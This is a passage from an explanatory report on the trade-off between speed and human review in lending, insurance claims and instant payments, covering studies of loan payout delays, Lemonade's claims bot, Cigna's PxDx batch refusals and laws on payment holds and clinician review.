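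The estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is 2.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1 to 10 points, or a fall in defaults of 3% to 39%. For first loans alone, the data are also compatible with no effect. The claim that the wait helped is fairly well supported, but the 21% figure is too uncertain to plan around.

The result held up when the researchers varied their analytical choices. They reran the clustering 1,000 times from random starting points, and the effect of the delay on repayment stayed positive in nearly all the runs. The estimate also changed little when they dropped anywhere from 0 to 40 minutes of applications after the cutoff, instead of 20. Borrowers on either side of the cutoff had similar ages, incomes, credit scores and family situations. The bias that worried the researchers most would have made delayed borrowers look worse, so if any of it remains,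 the estimate understates the benefit.

### What borrowers may have done differently

Burlando and colleagues checked whether the delay had driven unreliable people away before they got the money. Using a separate list of 580 borrowers who had cancelled after approval, they found that missing a batch did not make cancellation more likely. Cancelling meant contacting customer service, which few people bothered to do.

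In the first week, delayed borrowers repaid no more often than the others, so they weren't simply sending the money back when it arrived, either. A gap opened around day 17 and reached 4.8 percentage points by day 30. The wait therefore seems to have changed what people did with the loan, or how they found the money to repay it.

The researchers favour the idea that a night's delay led borrowers to spend the money more carefully, either because they thought again or because they talked to a partner. The effect was large among married borrowers and close to zero among unmarried ones. Among married borrowers, only overnight delays had a measurable effect. This is consistent with couples discussing the loan at home in the evening, but the researchers did not observe what borrowers bought or whether couples talked. Sorting loans by whether they arrived overnight can also distort the comparison,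 because missing the batch partly determines which loans arrive overnight. When the researchers instead sorted loans by whether people had applied before or after noon, the pattern was similar but weaker.

Another possibility is that the reason for borrowing had passed by the time the money arrived. Someone who wants to bet on tonight's match, for example, doesn't need the money tomorrow morning. The delay raised repayment by 14.2 points among borrowers with the best credit scores and by 3.3 points among the rest. People with good scores can usually get cheaper credit if they have time, so those who came to this lender were probably in a hurry.

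The same people could also most easily have borrowed elsewhere while they waited, and used that money to repay the delayed loan. The lender would then record a success while the borrower ended up with more debt. Burlando and colleagues could not rule this out because they had records from only one lender, and it is the most serious doubt about whether the wait helped borrowers. They found less support for strategic default, where people repay small loans quickly to qualify for a large one and then keep the money. If strategic default explained the effect, it should have been concentrated among customers who took new loans in quick succession, and it was not.

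### A wait without a review

The lender had approved these loans before the extra hours began, and no employee examined them during the delay, so any reconsideration was by the borrower. First-time borrowers got an identity call as part of processing on both sides of the cutoff. Returning customers, who got no call, also repaid more after a delay. The study is evidence for the value of waiting, but it does not show whether a person at the lender would have judged the applications better than the software did.

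A lender that starts sending doubtful cases to staff, and pays those loans out a day later, may see defaults fall and credit the reviewers with an improvement that came from the delay. To separate the effect of the review from that of the delay, it could pay some approved borrowers at once, make others wait until the next day, and have staff review a third group's applications during a wait of the same length. Comparing defaults in the two groups that waited would show the effect of the review.

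The value of waiting is clearer for the lender than for the borrower. If people who default repay nothing, a lender with a 73.3% repayment rate has to charge 36% on each loan just to get its money back. If waiting raises that rate by 5.6 points, to 78.9%, the lender has to charge 27%. Burlando and colleagues also found no sign that delayed customers were less willing to borrow again.

But the people in the study had already applied and did not expect the delay, so the lender's records could not show how many customers would go to a rival if the delay were advertised. Each lender might prefer that all lenders delay payouts, but be afraid to do so alone. The researchers suggest using delays selectively, for example to give past defaulters another chance.

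Repaying a loan protects a borrower's credit record and lets them borrow again. But the records don't show whether someone repaid comfortably or by skipping meals, or what happened to a person who needed the money that evening. The evidence also comes from one lender, one expensive product and a market where more than a quarter of loans went bad. Customers of the German furniture shop default less often, so a wait could prevent fewer defaults there.

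### Evidence that access to quick money helps

*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial in Nigeria that measured borrowers' welfare directly. The trial covered 46,937 new applicants to a lender that scores people on data from their smartphones. The lender approved a random half of them whatever their credit score, unless its fraud check flagged them, and held the other half to its usual minimum score. The first loans were worth about $3 to $35, at 15% to 22% interest a month.

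About three months later, the researchers interviewed applicants by phone. Among people whose scores would normally have meant refusal, automatic approval raised an index of well-being by 0.281 standard deviations, mostly because they reported fewer symptoms of depression. That is more than the average effect of cash-transfer programmes that give far larger sums. The researchers found no significant change in income, spending, the ability to cope with setbacks or women's economic position, and larger loans brought no further gain in well-being.

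The main analysis uses data from 1,618 people, less than 4% of those in the trial, because few answered the invitation. Many of them still owed money when they were interviewed, so the strain of repaying may have come later. When Björkegren and colleagues published the trial in 2025, they replaced the optimistic title with *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit*.

The trial gives reason not to assume that refusing a loan protects the applicant. It is weaker evidence that fast payouts help, because it compared getting a quick loan with having a lower chance of getting one, and did not assign anyone a slow loan. People's reasons for borrowing suggest that a wait would matter to some of them. When asked about all their recent loans, 37% mentioned medical expenses and 20% emergencies. Many more mentioned everyday needs, business or rent, and much of that borrowing could probably have waited until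 morning.

Wider reviews are less favorable to digital loans but don't find that they ruin the average customer. Blumenstock, Park and Robinson, one of whom also worked on the Nigerian trial, found little evidence of consistent benefits and no study with statistically significant harm. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit* also covers descriptive research, which has recorded more debt stress, hidden prices and predatory debt collection. The average effect can be near zero even if loans greatly help some borrowers and trap others in debt.

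Older evidence from American mortgages concerns a different kind of speed, the time from application to closing. In *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending*, Fuster, Plosser and colleagues (2019) compared lenders whose customers could complete the whole application online with all other lenders between 2010 and 2016. The online lenders took about 20% less time, a saving of some ten days. In the working paper, Fuster and colleagues tested whether these lenders had saved the time by checking borrowers less carefully. Among loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, the riskiest part of the market, the online lenders' default rates were about 25% lower, even after allowing for differences in credit scores and loan terms.

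The study compared firms without random assignment, so the online lenders may have attracted more reliable customers in ways the data don't capture. The online lenders still employed human underwriters, and saved time by importing bank and tax records electronically and processing applications centrally. When applications across the country doubled, processing times rose by 13.5 days at other lenders and by 7.5 days at the online lenders.

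The mortgage and Mexican results are compatible. Someone who gets a mortgage in forty days instead of fifty, because documents spend less time in a queue, still has weeks to reconsider. Someone who gets a small loan in two hours loses the only night she would have had to think it over, and may not have told her husband about it.

### Laws that make borrowers wait

A law can make every lender wait, so that none of them loses customers to a faster rival. Under Finnish rules that took effect in February 2010, a lender that granted a consumer loan between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. could not pay it out before 7 a.m. Finland has revised its consumer-credit law several times since, so the current wording may differ.

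The Finnish rule would have produced the kind of overnight delay that seemed to matter in Mexico, but Finnish borrowers could know about it. A person who wanted money at once could apply at 10:50 p.m. This would make the rule less effective and harder to evaluate, because people who applied just before 11 p.m. might differ from those who applied just after. In a 2011 survey of Finnish debt advisers, about half still named instant loans as the main cause of most of their clients' debt problems. That is weak evidence against the rule, since advisers meet only people in difficulty and many of the debts may have been older than the rule.

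A later Finnish reform, in force since October 2023, caps interest on credit at a reference rate plus 15 percentage points a year and requires online shops to present payment methods in a set order, according to the Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Reform of the Consumer Protection Act brings changes*. Over 30 days, 15% a year comes to a little over 1% of the loan. The Mexican lender, which needed 36% to cover its defaults, could not have operated on so little interest, with or without a waiting period. A price cap like this protects people by removing the most expensive loans from the market, but people with an urgent need and a poor credit record then have to look elsewhere.

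European Union law also gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most credit agreements, if they repay the money with the interest accrued. This right doesn't delay the payout, so it suits a borrower with an urgent bill better than a waiting period does. But it is of little use to someone who gambled the money away on the first night, whereas a wait before the payout might have stopped him.

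## Insurance claims: fast approval and human refusal

Policyholders rarely suffer when an insurer pays a claim too quickly, though borrowers may regret getting a loan too quickly. Lemonade, an American insurer founded in 2015, built its business around quick payment. It sells renters, home, car and pet insurance, mostly online, and its customers report losses to a chatbot called AI Jim.

### Three seconds for a coat

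On December 23, 2016, a customer claimed $979 for a stolen Canada Goose parka. According to Claims Journal, a trade publication, the insurer's bot compared the claim with the policy, ran 18 anti-fraud algorithms, approved the claim, sent payment instructions to the bank and told the customer, all within three seconds.

Lemonade beat that time in London on May 29, 2023. A customer locked his bicycle on a street in Bloomsbury and 15 minutes later found the chain cut and the bicycle gone. He reported the theft to the police, answered the bot's questions and recorded a short video. FF News's *New UK record?*, which carries the company's announcement, reports that he submitted the claim at 19:08:45 and that Lemonade approved it two seconds later. This time the software ran "dozens" of fraud checks.

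Lemonade does not disclose the details of those checks. Software can use stored data to check whether a policy is in force and covers theft, and whether a claim resembles earlier frauds, but it can't establish that a thief took the coat. An employee could have asked for a receipt, but few insurers would investigate much further for $979.

Lemonade called the coat claim a world record. Insurance Post's *Pop goes the bad rep* (2017) doubted that such a record officially existed and noted that the company admitted as much. Bailey (2023), in *Insurtech Lemonade sets record on claims processing, but not on profit*, reported that Guinness World Records has no standard for claims settlements. After the London claim, Lemonade's chief executive, Daniel Schreiber, called two seconds "the time to beat" and hoped others would rise to the challenge. So the company chose the deadline itself and invited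 its rivals to adopt it.

Trupanion, a rival pet insurer, challenged Lemonade's slogans about its speed, such as "World's Fastest Claims Payment", before the National Advertising Division, an American self-regulatory body. According to BBB National Programs' *Lemonade, Inc. Voluntarily Discontinues Certain Pet Health Insurance Claims* (2021), Lemonade dropped the slogans without conceding that they were misleading, and the division never examined whether they were true.

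Insurance law gives insurers far longer than three seconds. New York, where Lemonade began selling policies in 2016, gives an insurer 15 business days to accept or reject a claim once it has everything it asked for, and five more to pay. California allows 40 days for the decision and another 30 for the payment. British law sets no fixed deadline but requires payment within a reasonable time, which includes time to investigate.

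These limits have to cover difficult claims as well as easy ones, and a customer has good reason to want the money sooner. The London customer claimed in the evening on a public holiday. For someone in his position, it matters more that the bot works at any hour than that it works in seconds. He would hardly have noticed if an employee had spent ten minutes on his claim, but he would have noticed having to wait for one to come to work.

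### Paying, or calling in a person

In a blog post from its first months, Lemonade said that its algorithms decided only whether to handle a claim automatically. The bot would "either pay claims instantly or call in the human Jim", the head of the claims department. Under that rule, the software could not refuse a claim.

The company also argued that it had no reason to hold back payments. It took a flat fee from premiums and gave what was left over to charity, so it would earn the same whatever it paid out. Lemonade's *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2025, is more cautious. It describes an effort to "minimize incentives to deny legitimate claims" and lists the possibility that the company's AI may overpay claims among the main risks to shareholders. That warning suggests that Lemonade's profit does depend on claims.

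In 2020 Lemonade's bot handled about a third of claims from start to finish. By March 2025 the share had reached 55%, the company's chief claims officer, Sean Burgess, said in Claims Journal's *Lemonade Embraced AI in Claims From Inception*. The annual report gives roughly the same figure for the end of 2025, so automation grew little, if at all, after March. The bot takes the first report of a loss 96% of the time, but passes on claims that it isn't authorised to settle or that raise concerns. Lemonade advertises two-second payments, but people still work on about 45% of its claims.

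As in lending, cost is a second reason to automate. Burgess said the cost of handling a pet claim had fallen from $65 in 2020 to $19. Insurance Journal's *Lemonade Books Q3 Net Loss of $37.5 Million* (2025) put Lemonade's cost of handling claims at 7% of premiums and reported that the company expected to halve that ratio.

### The dispute over claim videos

In May 2021 Lemonade said on Twitter that its AI analysed customers' claim videos for fraud and could "pick up non-verbal cues" that traditional insurers missed. According to Vice, the company also claimed to collect up to 1,600 data points from a video of a customer answering 13 questions. Researchers objected that software cannot reliably read honesty from a face, and that systems sold for this purpose are biased. Lemonade deleted the posts two days later.

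Lemonade (2021) replied that "non-verbal cues" was a bad choice of words for facial recognition, which it used to find people who claimed under several identities. Human investigators reviewed the flagged claims. The company said it had never let AI reject a claim, and never would, because AI had shown biases across different communities. Its finance chief, Tim Bixby, told Claims Journal (2021) that the software looked for clues elsewhere, such as in the words customers used or left out.

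Input then pointed out that the reply seemed to contradict the company's own stock-market filings, which described a bot that resolved a third of claims without human involvement. Bixby explained that some refusals were simple. The policy might not have started when the loss occurred, or the loss might be smaller than the deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays. Mind Matters (2021) quotes a company statement that AI does not decide to reject claims, but that the bot may reject them "based on rules".

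So by 2021 Lemonade no longer strictly followed its original rule. Whether a machine-learning model or a fixed rule refuses a claim matters less to a customer than whether a person has looked at the case. The deductible rule is nearly harmless, since no employee could pay out on a $200 loss under a policy with a $250 deductible. A rule about start dates is riskier because a date in a database can be wrong. Lemonade could reduce that risk by showing the customer the date it relied on and offering to have a person check it.

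Fraud flags matter even when a person makes the final decision. Chris Gilliard, a professor who studies technology and discrimination, warned in Vice that people tend to believe a computer that labels someone a liar. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had trusted a label in much the same way. A customer whom the software wrongly flags waits longer and faces an investigator who already suspects her. If the software flags some groups more often without good reason, those groups get worse treatment even if the insurer refuses none of their claims. To detect this, an insurer would have to compare how often it refers honest claimants from different groups to investigators and how long they wait.

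### Cigna's 1.2-second refusals

In health insurance, many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported with The Capitol Forum that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, were completing this review in seconds. For the process, called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), Cigna staff listed tests and treatments and the illnesses for which each was acceptable. Software compares claims with the list and sends mismatches to a company doctor, who signs the refusals in batches. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds. According to internal documents, the company's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

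At that rate, 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken 50,000 hours, the full-time work of about 150 doctors over the two months. According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors had the authority to change the outcome, but they neither saw the patients' files nor had time to read them. Their sign-off therefore did not amount to human review.

The speed was meant to save money, not to meet an urgent deadline. The patients had already received their tests, and federal rules give an employer's health plan 30 days to decide a claim after treatment. Former executives told ProPublica that refusing a claim in the usual way, with a nurse and then a doctor looking at it, could cost a few hundred dollars. Alan Muney, who led the team that built PxDx, said it had been cheaper for Cigna to just pay many small claims.

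PxDx made refusals cheap enough to be worthwhile. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the system. It expected to refuse more than 17,800 extra claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per refusal. A company presentation warned of "a negative customer experience", but Cigna added the test. Cigna had previously paid for the test without reviewing claims either, so in this case the software did not take over a decision from doctors.

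Such a refusal can be hard to reverse. In 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna called the test medically unnecessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

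Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal against a PxDx refusal. At that rate, the 300,000 refusals would have led to 15,000 appeals, leaving 285,000 unchallenged. How many of those were wrong is unknown. In a letter to Cigna reported by ProPublica, the chair of a House of Representatives committee drew a comparison with the company's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within the public scheme for older people. Members of those plans appealed about one in five refusals to approve treatment in advance, and about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the unchallenged refusals may be wrong much less often. Still, it would be odd for careful first reviews to be overturned so often on appeal.

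Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" but declined to give details. It denied that PxDx let its doctors reject claims without examining them, and said the process speeds up payment by automatically approving routine claims with the right diagnosis codes. It also said the review comes after treatment, so nobody loses care. Hilton (2025), in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, quoted a company statement that most patients pay nothing extra after a refusal and that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm". In *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, Hilton reported that Cigna said only a small subset of services goes through PxDx.

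If most patients pay nothing extra, the harm to them is smaller than the number of refusals suggests. But the argument about speed supports only the fast approvals, since Cigna could pay matching claims at once and still have a doctor open the file when a claim doesn't match. Saying that a list is not an algorithm doesn't help much either. Cigna's list contains medical judgments that its staff made in advance about patients they had never met, whereas Lemonade's rules, as Bixby described them, concern dates and amounts.

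### The lawsuits against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, in Kisting-Leung v. Cigna. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), their lawyers said the complaint challenged doctors' use of PxDx to refuse thousands of claims "without meaningful medical review". A similar case, Snyder v. Cigna, began in Connecticut in November 2023. Cigna argued that the plaintiffs had relied on a misleading news article and misunderstood the process, according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023).

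In March 2025, the California judge, Dale Drozd, dismissed all six named plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits but let them file a revised complaint, as Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reported. According to Hilton, Drozd also accepted evidence from a Cigna medical officer that PxDx had not handled three of the plaintiffs' claims. But he allowed the plaintiffs to argue that Cigna had breached its duty to the people in its plans. Cigna argued that its doctors' control over PxDx met the plan's requirement that a medical director decide what was medically necessary. Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

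That ruling was about whether the lawsuit could continue, and no court has yet decided whether PxDx is unlawful. Most of the named plaintiffs are no longer in the case. One withdrew on August 12, 2026, in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), which left two. Twelve days later, the parties asked for a short extension in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The plaintiffs proposed to file by October 29, 2026, their arguments for class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027, more than five years after the refusals that ProPublica counted.

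### Laws that reserve refusals for clinicians

State legislators are acting before the courts have ruled. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" that a health insurer uses to judge medical necessity, so calling a system a list would do little to exempt it. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Insurers must also ensure that the software doesn't rely solely on group data, apply it fairly and let regulators inspect it.

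Several states passed related laws in 2025, with important differences in wording:

| State | In force | Rule for refusals based on medical necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | September 2025 | An automated system may not make them, wholly or partly |
| Maryland | October 2025 | An AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care |
| Nebraska | January 2026 | An AI-based algorithm may not be the sole basis |
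| Arizona | July 2026 | A medical director must review each one individually and use independent medical judgment |

Under Nebraska's wording, an insurer could argue that a doctor's signature means the algorithm was not the sole basis for a refusal, even if the doctor spent one second on it. California's and Arizona's laws make that argument harder because they describe what the doctor has to do. If ProPublica's account is right, Cigna's doctors refused claims in batches without looking at the patient's file, which would fail both tests. None of these laws sets a minimum review time, but a regulator could ask how many cases each doctor closes in a day. Cigna already recorded monthly totals for its doctors.

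The laws don't protect everyone. Most American workers insured through their jobs are in plans that the employer funds itself, and federal law largely exempts those plans from state insurance rules. Medicare Advantage plans also answer mainly to federal regulators, who require a physician or another suitable health professional to review a medical refusal before the plan issues it. Concern about software remains, however. NFP, an insurance broker, cites a US Senate committee report which found that AI-based claims software had contributed to a surge in refusals of post-acute care, the nursing and rehabilitation that follow a hospital stay.

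### Real-time approval and the time limits for care

The deadlines matter more when the insurer decides before treatment. In prior authorisation, a doctor has to get the insurer's agreement before giving a treatment, or the insurer may refuse to pay for it. Federal rules limit how long the insurer can take:

| Type of plan | Urgent request | Standard request |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage and Medicaid, since January 2026 (services other than drugs) | 72 hours | 7 days |
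| Employer health plans | 72 hours | 15 days, with a possible extension |

Medicare Advantage plans previously had 14 days for a standard request. Officials can shorten these periods as insurers become able to work faster, but some of the underlying medical deadlines are physical and can't be changed. Doctors usually have to give a clot-dissolving drug within about four and a half hours of the first symptoms of a stroke, so a 72-hour limit would be useless to such a patient. American law deals with this by barring insurers from requiring prior authorisation for emergency care. Lawmakers made the decision in advance, as protection engineers do when they set a relay, but they decided in favour of treatment, so the drug doesn't need rapid automated approval.

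Most other care lies between these extremes. A growing tumour sets a physical deadline, but a doctor at the insurer usually has time to read the file before then. A patient waiting for a knee scan may be in pain for an extra week without lasting damage. An insurer that cites medical urgency to justify automating refusals therefore has to explain why its staff couldn't have dealt with the urgent requests first.

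In June 2025 the main US insurers' associations announced a voluntary pledge on prior authorisation. Participating companies promised that in 2027 they would give at least 80% of electronic approvals in real time, provided that the request arrived with all the clinical documents. They also affirmed that medical professionals would continue to review requests not approved for clinical reasons, but set no real-time target for these refusals.

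Like Upstart's figure for automated loans, the target counts only approvals, so an insurer could meet it while refusing more requests or calling more of them incomplete. A more informative report would give the share of all requests that ended in approval, refusal or a demand for more documents, and the time each took. If software immediately approves almost every request for some treatment, the insurer might as well stop requiring authorisation for it. The same pledge included a promise to reduce the number of treatments that need authorisation.

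### Is a wrong refusal worse than a wrong approval?

Lemonade's original rule, the insurers' pledge and the state laws all allow software to approve claims but keep people involved in refusals. The main argument for this is that a wrong refusal can leave one person with a bill or without treatment, while the cost of a wrong approval falls on the insurer and, through premiums, on all its customers. Insurers also have a financial reason to look for wrong approvals. A wrong refusal saves the insurer money, and if the patient doesn't appeal, the insurer gets no sign that it made a mistake.

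A lender that wrongly refuses a good borrower loses the profit on the loan, but an insurer that wrongly refuses a valid claim keeps the money. In a hypothetical example, an insurer receives 1,000 claims for $400 each, of which 900 are valid. Software classes 600 as clear and pays them, although 6 are invalid. Of the 400 doubtful claims that remain, 306 are valid and 94 are not.

If the insurer refers the doubtful claims to staff, at $30 per claim, the staff approve 300 valid claims and 4 invalid ones. If the insurer uses software instead, it approves 270 valid claims and 10 invalid ones. It also wrongly refuses 36 people, of whom 2 (about 5%) appeal and win.

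| What happens to the doubtful claims | Valid claims left unpaid | Invalid claims paid, out of all 1,000 | Cost of review | Total cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff decide them | 6 | 10 | $12,000 | $373,600 |
| Software decides them | 34 | 16 | $0 | $352,800 |
| Software pays them all | 0 | 100 | $0 | $400,000 |

The insurer saves $20,800 by letting software refuse claims, even though the software wrongly approves more claims and wrongly refuses more. More than half of the savings, $11,200, is money the insurer owed to 28 more customers whose valid claims were refused. An insurer that judged its software by total cost would conclude that the change had worked.

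Wrong approvals do raise premiums. If these 1,000 claims come from 20,000 policyholders, paying every doubtful claim costs each policyholder $1.32 a year more than having staff decide, which in turn costs $1.04 more than letting software refuse those claims. Many people would pay an extra dollar a year for a better chance that the insurer pays their own valid claim. Muney's argument that everyone gains when insurers refuse unneeded care is stronger in health insurance, where the sums are far larger. But it justifies refusing only claims for unneeded care, and it does not show that a doctor can identify them in 1.2 seconds.

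The size of the claim also matters. If each claim in the example were worth $100, the $12,000 review would save less than $10,000, so the insurer would do better to pay all the doubtful claims. Cigna made the same calculation before PxDx. But this policy would become more expensive if people learned that the insurer never checked small claims, because they would submit more invalid ones. An insurer can guard against this by auditing a random sample of instant approvals later, when nobody is waiting.

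In health care, an approval can occasionally hurt the patient too. Muney said that PxDx was meant to stop care that Cigna considered unneeded or even harmful, and an insurer that questions a risky operation beforehand may protect the patient. But PxDx acted after treatment, so it could protect only future patients, by discouraging their doctors from ordering the same thing. Patients also need to be able to rely on an instant approval, because they would be safer with a slow answer if the insurer could approve an operation in seconds and refuse to pay a month later.

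The most practical objection to letting only people refuse claims is that it delays payment of the valid claims that the software refers to staff. In the example, 306 of the 400 people who wait for staff have valid claims. An insurer with too few reviewers could leave them waiting for weeks without formally refusing anyone. The rule therefore needs a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Michigan treats an overdue request for prior authorisation as granted. Under Medicare Advantage, a missed deadline counts as a refusal, and the patient has to appeal.

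## Instant payments: the ten-second rule and the power to delay

Lenders and insurers mostly choose how fast to promise an answer, but European law sets the deadline for instant bank transfers in euros. The money must reach the recipient's account within ten seconds, at any hour of any day. That speed also helps fraudsters, and several countries now allow or require banks to delay some payments.

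### How an instant transfer works

Banks used to bundle transfers and send the bundles to a payment system at set times. They send each instant transfer separately, as soon as the customer orders it. Suppose Anna pays a builder €500:

1. Anna's bank checks that she has the money and sets it aside.
2. It immediately sends the payment to the builder's bank.
3. The builder's bank credits his account and confirms that it has done so.
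4. Anna's bank tells her whether the money has arrived. If it has received no confirmation within ten seconds of getting her order, it has to restore her account to its earlier state.

Software carries out all four steps, and neither bank has time for human review. When banks sent payments in bundles, a customer who noticed a mistake in the afternoon could sometimes stop the payment before the bundle left. Once an instant transfer has arrived, Anna's bank can only ask the builder's bank to return it, and that bank generally needs his consent or a legal reason to take money out of his account. This helps honest sellers, who can hand over the goods without worrying that the buyer will reverse the payment.

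A fraudster can use those minutes to move the money on through "mule" accounts, which people lend or sell to criminals. The Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) notes that card networks typically let a buyer dispute a payment to a merchant, but transfers between accounts have no comparable safeguard. Brazil has tried to fill this gap for Pix, its instant payment system, with a special procedure for returning payments, though it can only recover money that the banks can still find. According to Banco Central do Brasil's *Voto 105/2025–BCB* (2025), the procedure has existed since November 2021, and the central bank's staff proposed improvements in August 2025.

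### Ten seconds by law

European banks agreed on a voluntary scheme for instant euro transfers in 2017. By 2024, at least a third of the EU's payment providers still did not offer them, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Instant Payments Regulation. An instant transfer is more useful when every bank can receive one, so lawmakers made the service compulsory in stages:

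| Type of firm | Must receive instant transfers by | Must send them by |
|---|---|---|
| Banks in euro countries | January 9, 2025 | October 9, 2025 |
| Banks in other EU countries | January 9, 2027 | July 9, 2027 |
| Payment and e-money institutions in euro countries | April 9, 2027 | April 9, 2027 |

In countries where banks charged more for instant transfers than for ordinary ones, few people used them. Some customers evidently liked the speed, but not enough to pay extra for it. The regulation now forbids the higher charge.

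The ten-second limit is still a commercial deadline, since legislators could allow a minute. But a bank that took a minute would break the law, even if its fraud team believed the extra time would catch more thefts. The article that sets the limit makes no exception for a payment that looks suspicious, so a bank with doubts has to look for grounds to refuse it. The European Commission has to report by 2028 on charges, sanctions checks and obstacles to wider use, but the regulation does not require it to examine whether the speed has increased fraud.

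Lawmakers also had to rearrange two checks to fit the deadline, the first of which was sanctions screening. Banks must not move money for people whose assets the EU has frozen, and many used to compare the names of both parties to every transfer with the sanctions list. This produced a great many matches, most of them false. An employee could clear a false match on an ordinary transfer, but not within the ten seconds allowed for an instant one, so banks rejected the instant transfers that were flagged.

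Since January 2025, each bank has instead had to check its own customers against the list at least once a day, and immediately whenever the list changes. Banks may not repeat this check during an instant transfer. The payer and the recipient have each already been checked by their own bank, and staff can investigate a match without holding up a payment. National law must allow fines of at least 10% of annual turnover for banks that neglect the daily check. Other kinds of sanctions and the rules against money laundering still apply to individual payments.

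The second check compares the recipient's name with the account number. Banks in euro countries have had to offer it free since October 2025, and they run it before the customer authorises the transfer, so it takes up none of the ten seconds. If Anna enters a name that doesn't match the account, her bank has to warn her that the money may go to someone else. If the name almost matches, the bank shows her the real one. She can pay anyway. Her bank has to refund her if the money goes to the wrong account because it failed to run the check properly, but not if it warned her correctly.

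This should catch a criminal who sends Anna the builder's invoice with a different account number. It is less effective against one who gives the mule's real name, or who tells her to expect a warning and ignore it. The sanctions check could move out of the payment because whether a person is on the list doesn't depend on what he is paying for. But whether a payment is fraudulent can depend on what a stranger told Anna on the phone five minutes earlier, which no bank could have checked the night before.

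### Britain's power to hold a payment

British transfers usually arrive within seconds too, but the law gave banks until the end of the next business day. In October 2024, *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* extended that deadline for suspicious payments. The change was aimed at authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending the money themselves. Password and fingerprint checks don't stop it, because the real customer passes them. According to EMM Legal, a law firm, the Treasury minister responsible wanted banks to have time to "break the fraudster's spell before money is sent".

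Banks can delay a payment only if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer has used fraud or dishonesty to bring it about. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains that the suspicion must be based on facts rather than speculation, but the bank doesn't need to know that fraud has occurred. An unusual payment is only a reason to inquire further, since many honest customers spend erratically.

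The bank has to establish its grounds for delaying a payment by the end of the business day after it receives the order. It can then hold the payment until the end of the fourth business day after receipt. For an order received on a Monday, those deadlines are Tuesday and Friday. DLA Piper's *Payment execution time limits* (2024) describes the change as adding 72 hours to the old limit.

The bank may use the time only to contact the customer, the police, the other bank or another relevant party, and must release the payment as soon as it is satisfied. By the end of the next business day, it must tell the customer about the delay, the reason for it, and any information or action it needs from her. It should not tell her if it comes to suspect that she is part of the fraud, or if telling her would be unlawful. The regulator also thinks banks will probably need staff whom customers can reach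 in real time, in a branch or by phone.

The British rule allows human review, though software usually has to pick out the suspicious payment first, while the customer still expects it to arrive in seconds. The person who then phones the customer can learn information the software doesn't have, such as who suggested the investment or whether someone has told her to lie to the bank. Unlike the Mexican loan queue, the hold gives both the customer and the bank a chance to reconsider.

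A phone call will not always work. Banks told the Financial Conduct Authority that a victim who trusts the fraudster may respond to a refusal by paying through another bank. They asked to use the hold to talk the victim out of paying, and the final guidance confirms that they may use it this way. Other respondents worried about the effect on honest purchases. A merchant who has not been paid may assume that the buyer has cancelled and keep the goods, and the payment may then arrive days later. If a hold makes a customer late with a bill, the bank must cover the resulting interest and charges, but not wider losses such as a missed investment.

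Total fraud losses before and after October 2024 can't show how well the hold works, because Britain also began requiring payment firms to reimburse victims of this kind of fraud on October 7, three weeks before the hold took effect. Having to refund victims gives banks a strong reason to improve all their defences, even without a power to delay. The regulator expects banks to record why they held each payment, for how long, and whether they eventually completed it. Those records could show how many honest customers had to wait. They would be less reliable on frauds prevented, because a bank might count a payment as stopped when the victim had sent the money from elsewhere.

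### Brazil's limits at night

Brazil launched Pix in November 2020, and within a year criminals were forcing people to make transfers on the spot. From October 4, 2021, the central bank let individuals send one another no more than R$1,000 (then a little under $200) between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m. Máximo, a reporter for Agência Brasil, attributed the limit to a rise in robberies and "lightning kidnappings", in which kidnappers hold people briefly while emptying their accounts. The limit also covered debit cards and older kinds of transfer, so criminals could not get around it by switching to those.

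Jornal do Tocantins reported that banks had asked for the new rules. Like a legal waiting period for loans, a limit on all banks meant that none had to risk losing customers by acting alone.

Unlike the British hold, a night limit caps the loss even when nobody recognises the crime. The right phone and the right password pass the software's checks, and a victim with a gun to his head will tell a bank employee whatever the kidnapper wants. Because the limit applies whether or not there is a crime, it also stops an honest person who needs to send R$3,000 at midnight.

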